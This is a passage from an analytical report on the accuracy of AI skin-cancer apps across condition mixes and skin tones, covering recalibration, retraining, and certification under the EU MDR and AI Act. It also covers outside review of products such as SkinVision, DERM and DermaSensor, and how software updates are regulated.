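The argument that accuracy depends on the mix of conditions rests largely on a Google and Stanford study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to Google's 2019 skin model on 2,250 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They counted an answer as correct if a dermatologist panel's main diagnosis was among the model's first three. The model scored 82.6% on cases from the sources it had trained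 on. At the new clinics, it scored 73.6% on photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% on those taken by patients.

Infections were more common at the new clinics than in the model's training data, while acne, eczema and ordinary moles were less common. The team selected 500 cases with clinicians' photographs and 500 with patients' photographs to match the mix of conditions in the development data. The model's accuracy rose to 83.6% on clinicians' photographs and 79.1% on patients'. The Stanford dermatologists who had originally handled the cases were about as accurate on this selection as before, so the selected cases weren't simply easier. In a separate analysis, some categories of condition were associated with the model's errors, but age, sex and skin type were not.

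The team also ran the comparison in the other direction. When they resampled the development cases to match the Stanford mix of conditions, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%, still about five points above the result on clinicians' photographs. By this calculation, condition mix explains less than half of the nine-point drop on those photographs, whereas by the earlier one it explained the whole drop. The team matched only 11 broad categories, and differences within a category may explain some of the rest.

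The finding on skin type is weaker than the one on condition mix. Only 63 cases came from people with skin types V or VI, so the model's measured accuracy on dark skin has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Skin type was unknown in more than 500 cases. The diagnoses treated as correct were also based on dermatologists' opinions of photographs, not on biopsies.

Kunwor and colleagues tried to compare the two effects using public data. A neural network first turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these into a score for each diagnosis. The team kept the features of four models fixed and fitted a new last layer for each set of images. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

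For a model trained on cancer images, balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar skin conditions to 0.21 on a collection consisting mostly of rashes, infections and other non-cancers. The team used the Stanford images to measure the effect of skin tone, and found a gap of 0.10 to 0.18 between each model's best and worst skin-type groups. They concluded that the change in conditions had the larger effect in all the models.

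Their results support this clearly only for the cancer model. The other three models lost 0.16 to 0.18 on the unfamiliar conditions, about the same as their skin-tone gaps. For DINOv3, the skin-tone gap was larger (0.18 against 0.16).

The tasks also had different numbers of possible answers, as the paper acknowledges. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.13 with eight categories, 0.14 with seven and 0.5 with two. If accuracy on each task is rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cancer model loses 0.49 on unfamiliar conditions and has a skin-tone gap of 0.28. The other three models each lose about 0.2 and have gaps between 0.20 and 0.36.

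The gaps between skin-type groups are too unreliable to show that skin tone matters more. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and with three groups of that size, chance alone would produce a difference of roughly 0.1 between the best and worst. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. The cancer model was also trained on dermoscopic images but tested on ordinary photographs, so the change of camera may explain part of its drop in performance.

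Other evidence confirms that unfamiliar conditions are a serious problem. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm's balanced accuracy in a 2019 international challenge fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a set designed to reflect the variety in clinics. Diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

Of these studies, the matched-patient study comes closest to what a mole checker does, because it tested whether models flagged biopsied cancers. The mix of conditions explains some of its results too, but DeepDerm's gap in sensitivity was still 40 percentage points on common conditions alone. The study included so few common cancers on dark skin that the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 67 points.

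These findings are compatible, since a model might name eczema equally well on every skin tone and still miss melanomas on dark skin. The mix of conditions is probably the main cause of error when an app is used on diseases absent from its training data. Neither Rikhye et al. nor Kunwor et al. had enough data to rule out a large effect of skin tone on missed cancers.

### What recalibration can recover

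If only the disease rates have changed, a developer can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the basis of the method. For each diagnosis, the developer divides its rate in the new population by its rate in the old one, multiplies the model's probability by the result, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

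Suppose a model gives a mole a 60% chance of being melanoma, and its probabilities are accurate for a clinic where 18% of lesions are melanomas. The corrected probability is 17% in a population where 3% of lesions are melanomas, and 2% in one where 0.3% are.

Recalibration gives users a more accurate probability, but it doesn't make a two-class classifier any better at telling cancers from harmless lesions. Every lesion keeps its place in the ranking, so the AUC stays the same, although the developer can choose a new threshold. In a model with hundreds of possible diagnoses, recalibration can also change which ones the user sees, by moving a locally common condition into the first three suggestions.

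The correction requires the cancer rate among the new users, which a company selling an app to the public may not know. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains that detecting a label shift takes confirmed diagnoses from before and after release. Some methods estimate the new rate from the model's outputs alone, but they depend on further assumptions. In the simplest version, for two possible answers, the estimate is

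*r* = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the Basel study, SkinVision flagged 18.6% of the lesions. The German clinic's figures of 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity then give an estimated melanoma rate of (0.186 − 0.21) / 0.67, or about minus 4%, which is impossible. The estimate is negative because the app raised fewer false alarms in Basel than the German figures predicted. When cancer is rare, nearly all warnings are false alarms, so a small error in the specificity affects the estimate more than the number of cancers does.

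Recalibration can also make a model worse for the people it already suited. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared calibration methods on eight classification tasks. Methods that made a model's probabilities more accurate on data that differed from its training data often made them less accurate on data similar to it.

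### What retraining the last layer can recover

Rikhye and colleagues compared recalibration with several kinds of retraining and tested each on the same 80% of the Stanford cases. The table shows how often the model's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

| Change to the model | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Recalibrate the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
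| Retrain fully on the old images, resampled to the Stanford condition mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain fully with a random fifth of the Stanford cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain fully with Stanford cases chosen to cover conditions rare in the old data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retrain only the last layer with those chosen cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| Retrain only the last layer, then recalibrate | 85.9% | 84.2% |

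Recalibration alone recovered four points on clinicians' photographs and eight on patients'. According to the paper, this requires only the expected mix of conditions, but the team fitted the correction using the diagnoses from a fifth of the Stanford cases. A company without labelled cases from its new users might gain less.

Adding examples of the missing conditions brought the largest improvement, and choosing them deliberately worked much better than taking a random fifth. Retraining only the last layer worked at least as well as retraining the whole model and takes much less computation. This suggests that the existing features already distinguished the unfamiliar conditions, and that the model only needed to learn which features corresponded to which diagnoses.

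The method fails if the features don't contain the necessary information. The cancer model tested by Kunwor and colleagues scored 0.21 on unfamiliar conditions even with a new last layer fitted to them, and 0.19 when that layer was fitted to only ten examples per category. Images of the same condition were barely closer together in this model's features than chance would produce. Two models trained on a wide range of skin images reached 0.41 and 0.39 with ten examples per category. Oddly, they did slightly worse with far more examples, so the team may not have fitted the layer well to the larger set.

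Neither approach has been proven to fix differences in performance between skin tones. In the Google study, retraining on the chosen cases didn't change how the model performed across demographic groups, and the study included so few people with skin types V and VI that it could hardly have shown an improvement for them. Daneshjou and colleagues did close the AUC gap, but they did so using images of confirmed cancers on dark skin.

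Developers without such images can generate artificial ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a skin model on American cases and tested it on Australian ones. In an experiment where one sex had at most 100 training images, adding artificial images raised sensitivity for high-risk conditions by 63.5% compared with the original model and narrowed the gap between the sexes. The researchers don't recommend this as a replacement for collecting representative data. Certification would still require testing on real photographs, because a test on generated images would partly measure how accurately the generator depicted the disease.

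### What a certificate would have to state

A certificate giving SkinVision's sensitivity as 88% would be true of one set of lesions from one German clinic. To be useful elsewhere, it would have to list sensitivity and specificity for a particular version and threshold of the app, broken down by skin type, kind of lesion, type of phone and who took the photograph. It would also have to give the number of cancers behind each figure and its margin of error. A health insurer could then calculate the overall sensitivity for its own members and the positive predictive value at their cancer rate.

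*Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* argues that researchers studying tuberculosis tests should evaluate how sensitivity and specificity vary with disease prevalence and the threshold for a positive result. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* adds that researchers should report the uncertainty for each subgroup and choose the subgroups before a test. Otherwise, a manufacturer could try several groupings and publish the one in which the differences look smallest.

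The Basel study could supply one entry in such a certificate. The entry would cover SkinVision version 6.8.1, used on photographs that staff took with an iPhone SE of pigmented lesions on high-risk adults with skin types I to IV. It would report that the app flagged five of six melanomas, with a very wide margin of error. The entries for skin types V and VI, lesions without pigment and photographs taken by users would be blank.

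Measuring accuracy separately for every combination of conditions would take more cancers than most app companies could find. Three skin-type groups, two kinds of phone and two kinds of photographer make 12 combinations, so at 62 cancers each a manufacturer would need 744. An assessor could reasonably ask for separate figures only where earlier research gives a reason to expect a difference. For a mole checker, that certainly includes skin tone and who takes the photograph.

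The manufacturer could exclude the remaining blanks from the app's intended purpose. That protects users only if the app enforces the limit, because someone with type VI skin is unlikely to read a certificate before photographing a mole. The app could ask about skin type and decline to give a rating for types on which nobody has measured its accuracy. It would also need to detect unfamiliar conditions, which is harder because a classifier can give a confident score to a disease that was not in its training data.

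## What an assessor examines and whether outside review closes the gap

When a notified body reviews a mole-checking app, it works mainly from documents. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reads the technical documentation, where the evidence on accuracy comes from studies that the manufacturer ran, paid for or found in the literature. The assessors can ask for further tests, but how firmly they can insist depends on what the rules require for accuracy, both overall and in different groups of people.

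### The parts of the file

Assessors judge everything else in the file against the intended purpose. Under the MDR, the manufacturer should name the patients, conditions and users the device is meant for, and anyone who shouldn't use it. "Adults who want to check a skin spot" would probably be enough. The manufacturer doesn't have to mention skin type, but if it writes "adults" without restriction, it has in effect claimed that the app works for all adults. An assessor could then reasonably ask for results on type VI skin.

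The risk analysis lists the ways the device could harm someone and estimates how likely and how serious each one is. For a mole checker, the list has to include a missed melanoma. The manufacturer must reduce the risks as far as possible and show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, but it sets its own scale of likelihood and severity. If it estimates the likelihood of a missed melanoma from overall sensitivity, a high risk for a small group won't show up in the estimate.

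For the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer writes a plan that specifies the target groups, the expected benefits and the measures it will use to decide whether the benefits are worth the risks. It must also justify the amount of clinical evidence it considers necessary. If it runs a clinical investigation, the MDR requires enough observations for valid conclusions, and the study plan must cover how well the participants represent the target population. This is about the closest the MDR comes to requiring evidence by skin type. Makers of class III devices generally have to run such an investigation, but the maker of a class IIa app may be able to rely on published studies or data from a similar device. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to revise the MDR would widen the definition of clinical data to include published studies without peer review, and let more manufacturers do without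 clinical data.

The MDR requires diagnostic devices to have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for their intended purpose, and requires manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. Makers of mobile software must also account for conditions such as the light where people use it, and devices for lay people must work despite expected variation in users' technique. An assessor who received only photographs taken by clinic staff would therefore have good legal grounds for asking for more. But the MDR sets no minimum sensitivity or number of cancers; the calculation that a usable estimate needs about 60 cancers per group comes from statistics.

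The last part is the labelling. The instructions must give the target groups, the performance characteristics and any limitations or remaining risks. Missing evidence is easiest to deal with here, because a sentence such as "not tested on very dark skin" takes little effort to write and few users will read it.

### What the AI Act adds on accuracy

The AI Act is more explicit about groups. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy", and the technical documentation must list the metrics used, justify them and report accuracy for the specific groups the system is intended to be used on. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be sufficiently representative, to have suitable statistical properties for those groups, and to reflect the geographical and practical setting of the intended use. A file that met these requirements would come much closer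 to the certificate described in the previous section.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses melanoma detection to identify four choices the Act still leaves to the developer: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what result is good enough.

The choice of metric alone can greatly change how good an app looks. Suppose 3% of 10,000 lesions are melanomas and an app has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, as SkinVision had in one German clinic. The second column gives the results of a program that clears every lesion.

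| Measure | The app | Clearing every lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 79% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 0% |
| Specificity | 79% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | No warnings |
| Share of cleared lesions that are harmless | 99.5% | 97% |

Every figure for the app is correct, and a manufacturer could justify most of them in its documentation. The app is less accurate overall than a program that never finds a cancer.

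A developer can also merge several measures into one score, such as the F-score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has an adjustable weight for their relative importance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the weight doesn't act proportionally, so an outsider would struggle to tell from the score how the developer balanced missed cancers against false alarms. Separate figures are easier to check, but somebody still has to set a minimum for each.

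The third choice concerns the test data. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the training and test sets the same proportions of, say, men and women or cancers and harmless lesions. With several characteristics, there are soon too few images to match every combination. A developer may then match each characteristic separately and still have almost no dark-skinned women in the test set. Stratified sampling also only makes the test set resemble the rest of the developer's collection. If that collection came from clinics in northern Europe, the test set did too. Developers also decide whether to keep all photographs of one patient in the same set. If they don't, the test partly measures how well the model recognises skin that was in its training data.

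The hardest question is how well the app must perform. An assessor can compare it with a human, but dermatologists differ from one another, and the right comparison depends on what the app replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor could be less accurate. A consumer app is hard to classify this way because it supplements the doctor for a user who would never have made an appointment, but replaces the doctor for one who cancels an appointment after a "low risk" result.

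The Act's wording on groups also leaves a gap. A provider must report accuracy for the groups on whom it intends the system to be used, so one that excludes skin types V and VI from the intended purpose doesn't have to report on them. A provider that includes them might still divide its results only by age and sex. The Act never mentions skin type, but it does require providers to look for biases that could affect people's health, and an assessor could argue that skin type is an obvious one to check.

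Testing by skin type also means recording sensitive personal data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The maker of a class I mole checker could use it, so privacy law is a weaker excuse for not having figures by skin type.

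### Who checks a high-risk system

Outside medical devices, the "high-risk" label does not usually require an independent body to check the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) describes the two available procedures. Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and documentation, while under Annex VII a notified body checks them. Most providers of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as software that ranks job applicants, may choose internal control. Internal control is a form of self-declaration, although the provider has to meet more detailed requirements than the maker of a class I device.

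Buscemi and colleagues also distinguish controls from testing. Controls check a company's processes and documents, for example whether it keeps logs or has a plan for human oversight. Testing means running the system and measuring what it does. Their list of verification activities contains both, but the only activity under "accuracy and uncertainty" is a check that the model's confidence scores match its performance. A mole checker could pass that check and still miss many cancers, because its confidence scores can match its performance even when it is poor at telling lesions apart.

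A medical device that needs a notified body under the MDR doesn't go through a separate assessment for the AI Act. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, stresses that the same body covers both laws in one procedure. The AI Act also lets that body do more than read the provider's file. It can access the training and test data where it needs them, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. An assessor with that access could count the cancers on dark skin in the test set in an afternoon, if the images have labels.

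None of this has applied to any skin product yet. According to the certification company DQS, notified bodies were still certifying AI devices under the MDR alone in March 2026, and the Act's duties for such devices don't start until August 2028.

### Researchers who certified their own system

An experiment in Austria gives an idea of what internal control might look like in practice. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a program that recognises emotions in faces. The program was a rebuilt version of software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire covering fairness, reliability, transparency, human control, safety and data protection.

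The exercise clearly improved the software. The first version chose correctly among four emotions in 54% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The assessment led the team to check the model's confidence, which averaged only 27%. The model gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities, which the accuracy figure did not show. The original data also had no information on age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked for unequal performance across these groups. The team added images, used software to estimate these characteristics and trained a larger model. Its accuracy was 68%, but on a different mix of images, so the better model may not account for the whole gain.

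The team then passed the new version on fairness and on reliability, which required at least 60% accuracy. Accuracy was about 70% on white faces and 62% on African-American ones, a gap the team considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was 45.6%, well below the minimum. The team had found no more training images of older people and reasoned that this group was not the installation's main audience. It acknowledged that for other uses, the problem would have to be solved before certification.

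That reasoning is defensible for an art installation, and Autischer and colleagues report the figure openly. But a company could use the same reasoning to excuse weaker results on dark skin. The minimum applied to the average, and the people who ran the test decided which gaps were acceptable and justified the exception by citing the intended audience. An outside assessor might have accepted all of this too, but would at least have had no stake in the system passing.

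Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate has limits. They examined only two of the six areas, and lack of time made them leave out others with a similar level of risk. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not an official European standard, so following it creates no legal presumption that a system complies. A company would also need a quality management system, a plan for monitoring the system in use and the formal declaration of conformity, and it would have to check that its use of emotion recognition was legal. The Act would not currently allow internal control for this product, because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, where a provider may certify itself only if it applies official standards or specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

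### Standards and assessors that are not ready

Official European standards, known as harmonised standards, could in principle settle the questions that the AI Act leaves open. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that, early in 2026, only the standard on quality management had completed its public enquiry. The drafts on accuracy, data quality and bias, which matter most for a mole checker, had not entered theirs. The standards bodies had taken exceptional measures to speed up the work and were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026. In July, legislators cited the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

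The finished standards will probably cover procedure more than results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover how to select, measure and document metrics, but to let the provider decide what error rate is acceptable. This is a reasonable expectation because the same standard has to apply to AI used for checking moles, grading exams and controlling borders, and European standards bodies usually avoid value judgments. Medical device standards are similar. ISO 14971, for example, sets out how to manage risk but lets the manufacturer decide which risks are acceptable.

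Notified bodies for medical devices may need a new designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB expects that countries can't start designating them before early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess every AI device concerned. Team-NB predicts bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if nothing changes. Its members would do this work and want an easy route to designation, so they have an interest in predicting problems. But the prediction is plausible, because the MDR began with too few notified bodies and the EU had to extend its deadlines repeatedly.

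### Three products that passed outside review

Three products that look for skin cancer have been through outside review in Europe, and they ended up in three different classes.

| | SkinVision | DermaSensor | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A user's phone photograph | Light scattered by the lesion, measured with a handheld device | A dermoscopic image taken by healthcare staff |
| Who acts on the result | The user | A doctor | The software can clear a patient without a doctor |
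| EU class | IIa | IIb | III |
| Evidence by skin type | No figures in the announcement of its certificate | Sensitivity of 96% on types I–III and 92% on types IV–VI | Tested mainly on types I–IV |

All three products can miss a melanoma. Their classes differ because Rule 11 classifies software by the role its manufacturer gives it. The product that involves no health professional in taking the picture or reading the result has the lowest class.

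SkinVision (2025) announced its class IIa certificate on 5 August 2025, after years of selling the app as a class I device. It wrongly called class IIa, the second lowest of four classes, "the highest medical device standard for proven safety and reliability". The company said independent experts had confirmed that the app performed consistently across phone types and lighting conditions. That would be an improvement on the results of the Rotterdam study, in which the app did better on iPhones than on Android phones. The announcement includes no figures to support the claim and no mention of skin type.

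The notified body may have seen much more. SkinVision could have submitted good results on dark skin, or the assessors could have accepted a file without any. The public can't tell which, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Users can therefore learn from a class IIa app's certificate that somebody checked the evidence, but not what that evidence was.

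DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, went through the strictest procedure. Staff photograph the lesion using a phone with a dermoscopic lens, and DERM sorts patients referred for suspected skin cancer. It had been in class IIa in Britain since 2022 and received its European class III certificate in February 2025. In *DERM makes medical history as world’s first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, Skin Analytics reported "a 99.8% accuracy rate in ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists.

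This figure is presumably the share of cleared lesions that are harmless, which depends heavily on how common cancer is. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 lesions are cancers and the software clears half of the harmless ones. At 99.8%, it would have missed about 10 of 500 cancers, a sensitivity of 98%. If only 0.5% of the lesions were cancers, it would have missed about 10 of 50 at the same figure, a sensitivity of 80%. Because skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, a device could reach 99.8% among them while missing a much larger share of their cancers.

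A 2026 poster by the company's staff, *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, reports sensitivities of 94.6% to 98.1% for different types of cancer and precancer in British clinics, with narrow margins of error. If those figures are accurate, DERM is considerably better than the consumer apps. But it also has the advantage of trained staff and a special lens, so the difference can't be credited to the stricter review.

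The clearest public statement about DERM and dark skin appears in a different review, by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use, and must consider their effect on equality. Its assessment records the company's position that DERM had mainly been evaluated on Fitzpatrick types I to IV and "should be used with caution" on other skin types. NICE also notes that DERM can't assess lesions on the palms and soles, which are more common in people with black and brown skin, so patients with these lesions go straight to a dermatologist. This protects them from a wrong answer, but they benefit less from the shorter waiting times that are the main argument for buying DERM.

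In 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years on condition that further evidence is collected (NICE, *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*). The company's list of publications now includes a multicentre study of DERM on darker skin tones. So a device in the highest EU class went on sale with an acknowledged gap in its evidence, and a buyer's adviser put that gap on record.

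Skin Analytics also offered a weaker defence in its equality assessment for the health service, writing that DERM's assessments "do not discriminate" because they use only the image and no demographic factors. But the image shows the patient's skin colour, so accuracy can still vary with it. DeepDerm also used no demographic data, and it missed far more cancers on dark skin than on light skin in the Stanford study. An assessor should not accept the absence of a skin-type field as evidence of equal accuracy.

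The American regulator, the FDA, dealt with the gap most directly. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a lesion and analyses what comes back. The device is meant for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on lesions that already look suspicious. The FDA required the company to test it further after authorisation in groups representative of the American population, including those with few melanomas in the original studies. The requirement doesn't protect patients examined in the meantime, and rare cancers will be just as hard to find in the new studies.

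DermaSensor reported similar performance in both skin-type groups in its main trial of more than 1,000 patients, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.76. The 92% sensitivity on types IV–VI is less reassuring if it is based on few cancers. If the device had flagged 23 of 25, for example, the true figure could be from about 74% to 99%. The result may also come mostly from patients with type IV skin. Still, DermaSensor gave figures by skin type that outsiders can question, and SkinVision's announcement gave none.

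Outside review has probably done some good in these cases, because companies had to assemble evidence and the FDA used its decision to require more. But three products are too few to show whether reviewed devices are more accurate than self-declared ones. Neither SkinVision nor Skin Analytics gave a sensitivity for dark skin when it announced its European certificate, and the EU rules don't require one.

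### When the product differs from the file

Breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are the best-known case of a device that failed despite review by a notified body. The French company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before the French authorities stopped sales in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and inspected its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP hid the industrial silicone during the visits, and its founder later went to prison for fraud.

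When a patient with PIP breast implants sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced visits or test devices themselves. They had to act only if they had evidence that something was wrong. The MDR closed part of this gap by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would allow unannounced audits only when there is a specific reason. This would save work, but PIP's assessors had no obvious reason for one until after patients had received the implants.

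A mole checker can fail without any fraud. PIP's documents described a product that the company was not selling, and a surprise visit or a laboratory test could have exposed the difference. The file for a mole checker may describe the app accurately without showing that it works badly for some people. Assessors have to ask for evidence that isn't in the file, or test the app themselves, to find that out.

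### The cost of more review

Every additional demand takes time that notified bodies don't have. The Commission's 2025 document reports that some devices, especially innovative and niche ones, have become less available under the MDR, and that heavy requirements may lead small companies to withdraw products or delay new ones. Reduced access to devices can also harm patients.

The same document traces the delays to several causes that reinforce one another. Slow designation of notified bodies limits capacity and makes oversight uneven, so different bodies assess similar devices differently. Manufacturers also prolong reviews by submitting incomplete clinical evidence. That weakens the case for requiring less evidence, since a manufacturer that knew in advance what to submit would be less likely to send an incomplete file.

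Parts of the Commission's proposal aim to speed up review without reducing it. Notified bodies would hold structured talks with manufacturers before and after an application, small companies would pay lower fees, and breakthrough devices would get priority. Other parts would save time by checking less, for example by examining only one representative file for a whole portfolio. The EANM (2026), an association of nuclear medicine specialists, calls certification of software too complex, slow and expensive, but the remedies it proposes are clearer guidance and more capacity at notified bodies. Although its members are among those who wait for the devices, it supports a robust system in principle.

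A shared test would be one practical way to save time in assessing skin apps. Article 15 of the AI Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them. Notified bodies could jointly hold a collection of images of biopsied lesions, with enough cancers on every skin type, and run each app on it. They would have to keep the images secret so that companies couldn't train on them, and add new ones as phone cameras changed. The test would not show how well people photograph their own moles, so manufacturers would still need a study with real users. But it would replace dozens of small, incompatible studies and help companies that are too small to find 60 cancers on dark skin by themselves.

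## Updates and the search for failures after sale

The evidence in an app's file can stop applying because the company changes the software or because different people start using it. EU law has detailed rules for software changes. If only the users change, the law relies on the company to notice that something has gone wrong.

### One update to SkinVision

*Development of Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer Risk Assessment* (de Carvalho, 2019) reports that SkinVision, launched in 2011, had reached its fifth major version by October 2018. One co-author was affiliated with the company and another advised it, so the paper is more reliable on the app's history than on its merits. The first three versions applied hand-written rules about the pattern of a mole and looked only for melanoma in pigmented lesions. The fourth, in July 2016, added lesions without pigment and other kinds of skin cancer.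 The fifth, in January 2018, replaced the rules with machine learning.

Thissen, Udrea and colleagues (2017) describe in *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions* how the company extended the app to lesions without pigment. They photographed 341 lesions at a hospital in Eindhoven, recalibrated the algorithm on the first 233 and tested it on the other 108. Freeman and colleagues give the old version's results on the same 108 lesions as percentages, from which the counts in the table were calculated.

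| Version | Cancers and precursors flagged (of 35) | Harmless lesions flagged (of 73) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 18 | 26% | 75% |
| Recalibrated | 25 | 32 | 71% | 56% |
| Recalibrated, with questionnaire | 28 | 16 | 80% | 78% |

The original version flagged 26% of the cancers and 25% of the harmless lesions, so its warnings barely distinguished the two in this sample. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company had designed that version to find melanomas and only three of the 35 were melanomas. The recalibrated version flagged 16 more cancers and precursors, but also raised 14 more false alarms.

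The same update seemed to make much less difference on the 144 pigmented lesions from the German clinic. The app flagged 23 of the 26 melanomas, up from 19, and false alarms rose from 20 to 25. An assessor who saw only the German results would have concluded that specificity had barely fallen.

Three other studies of SkinVision didn't report which version they tested. According to De Carvalho's paper, one of them, published in 2018, tested an algorithm that the company had replaced in July 2016. De Carvalho also complains that algorithms change faster than journals can publish, and that a review from December 2018 may have been out of date when it appeared because it covered only articles published before August 2016. The complaint is fair, but it also lets a company dismiss any bad result by saying that the tested version no longer exists. The best reply is to run the old and new versions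 on the same lesions, as was done in Eindhoven. The MDR makes versions easier to track because software needs a new product identifier when a modified algorithm changes its performance, and studies could quote that identifier.

### When an update needs a new assessment

SkinVision was a class I device when it was recalibrated, so no notified body had to approve the change. Updates to self-declared apps still need no such approval under the MDR. The manufacturer updates its own file and decides whether the declaration of conformity still holds.

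A company with a notified body must report planned substantial changes, and for the riskiest devices it needs approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Apps in the transition period face the stricter ban on significant changes, which OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* (2026) describes. If SkinVision had extended its app to new kinds of lesion in 2022 instead of 2016, it would have needed full MDR certification before releasing the update.

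The European Commission's proposed revision of the MDR would have notified bodies sort changes more finely, into those a manufacturer can make without telling the notified body, those it must report but can make without approval, and those that need approval first (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025).

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after sale that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. A system modified in this way counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment.

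SkinVision's fourth version would probably have met this definition, because it was meant for more kinds of lesion and cancer. The fifth, which replaced hand-written rules with machine learning, probably would have too. Routine retraining is harder to classify because the Act sets no minimum level of accuracy. If specificity falls from 78% to 70% and the purpose stays the same, the provider can argue that 70% is still "appropriate" and that the change therefore doesn't affect compliance.

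Changes that the provider planned from the start, and that the first conformity assessment covered, are exempt from a new assessment. If a notified body carried out the first assessment, it has at least seen the plan. Under internal control, the provider both writes and approves the plan, so it decides how broad the exemption is.

For a mole checker, none of this applies before August 2028, and under the Commission's proposal for the MDR it may never apply directly.

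### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a detailed procedure for planned changes. When a company applies to sell an AI device, it can also ask for approval of a range of future changes. Its plan describes the changes and how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

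A plan for a mole checker might let the company retrain the classifier every three months without changing its purpose. Before each release, the company would test the old and new versions on the same set of biopsied lesions. It could release the new version only if sensitivity had not fallen in any skin-type group and overall specificity had fallen by no more than five percentage points.

SkinVision's recalibration would have met the specificity limit on the German lesions but missed it by a wide margin on the Eindhoven ones. The plan therefore has to specify the test lesions as well as the limits, and include enough lesions. If the test set contains 16 cancers on dark skin, one additional miss lowers sensitivity by about six points, so the rule could block a good update because of a single chance error. It could also pass a version that is worse on dark skin but happens to do well on those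 16 cancers.

In a notice about the guidance, the FDA said that digital health technologies should meet the needs of diverse populations. This helps users with dark skin only if the company's plan includes a limit for them.

For a learned system, advance approval is clearly better than the European transition rules. The EU may adopt something similar. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that notified bodies could agree on plans for changes with manufacturers, who could then make those changes without prior notification. The plans would also cover AI software, according to a second RAPS report.

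### Whether an updated system is still the same system

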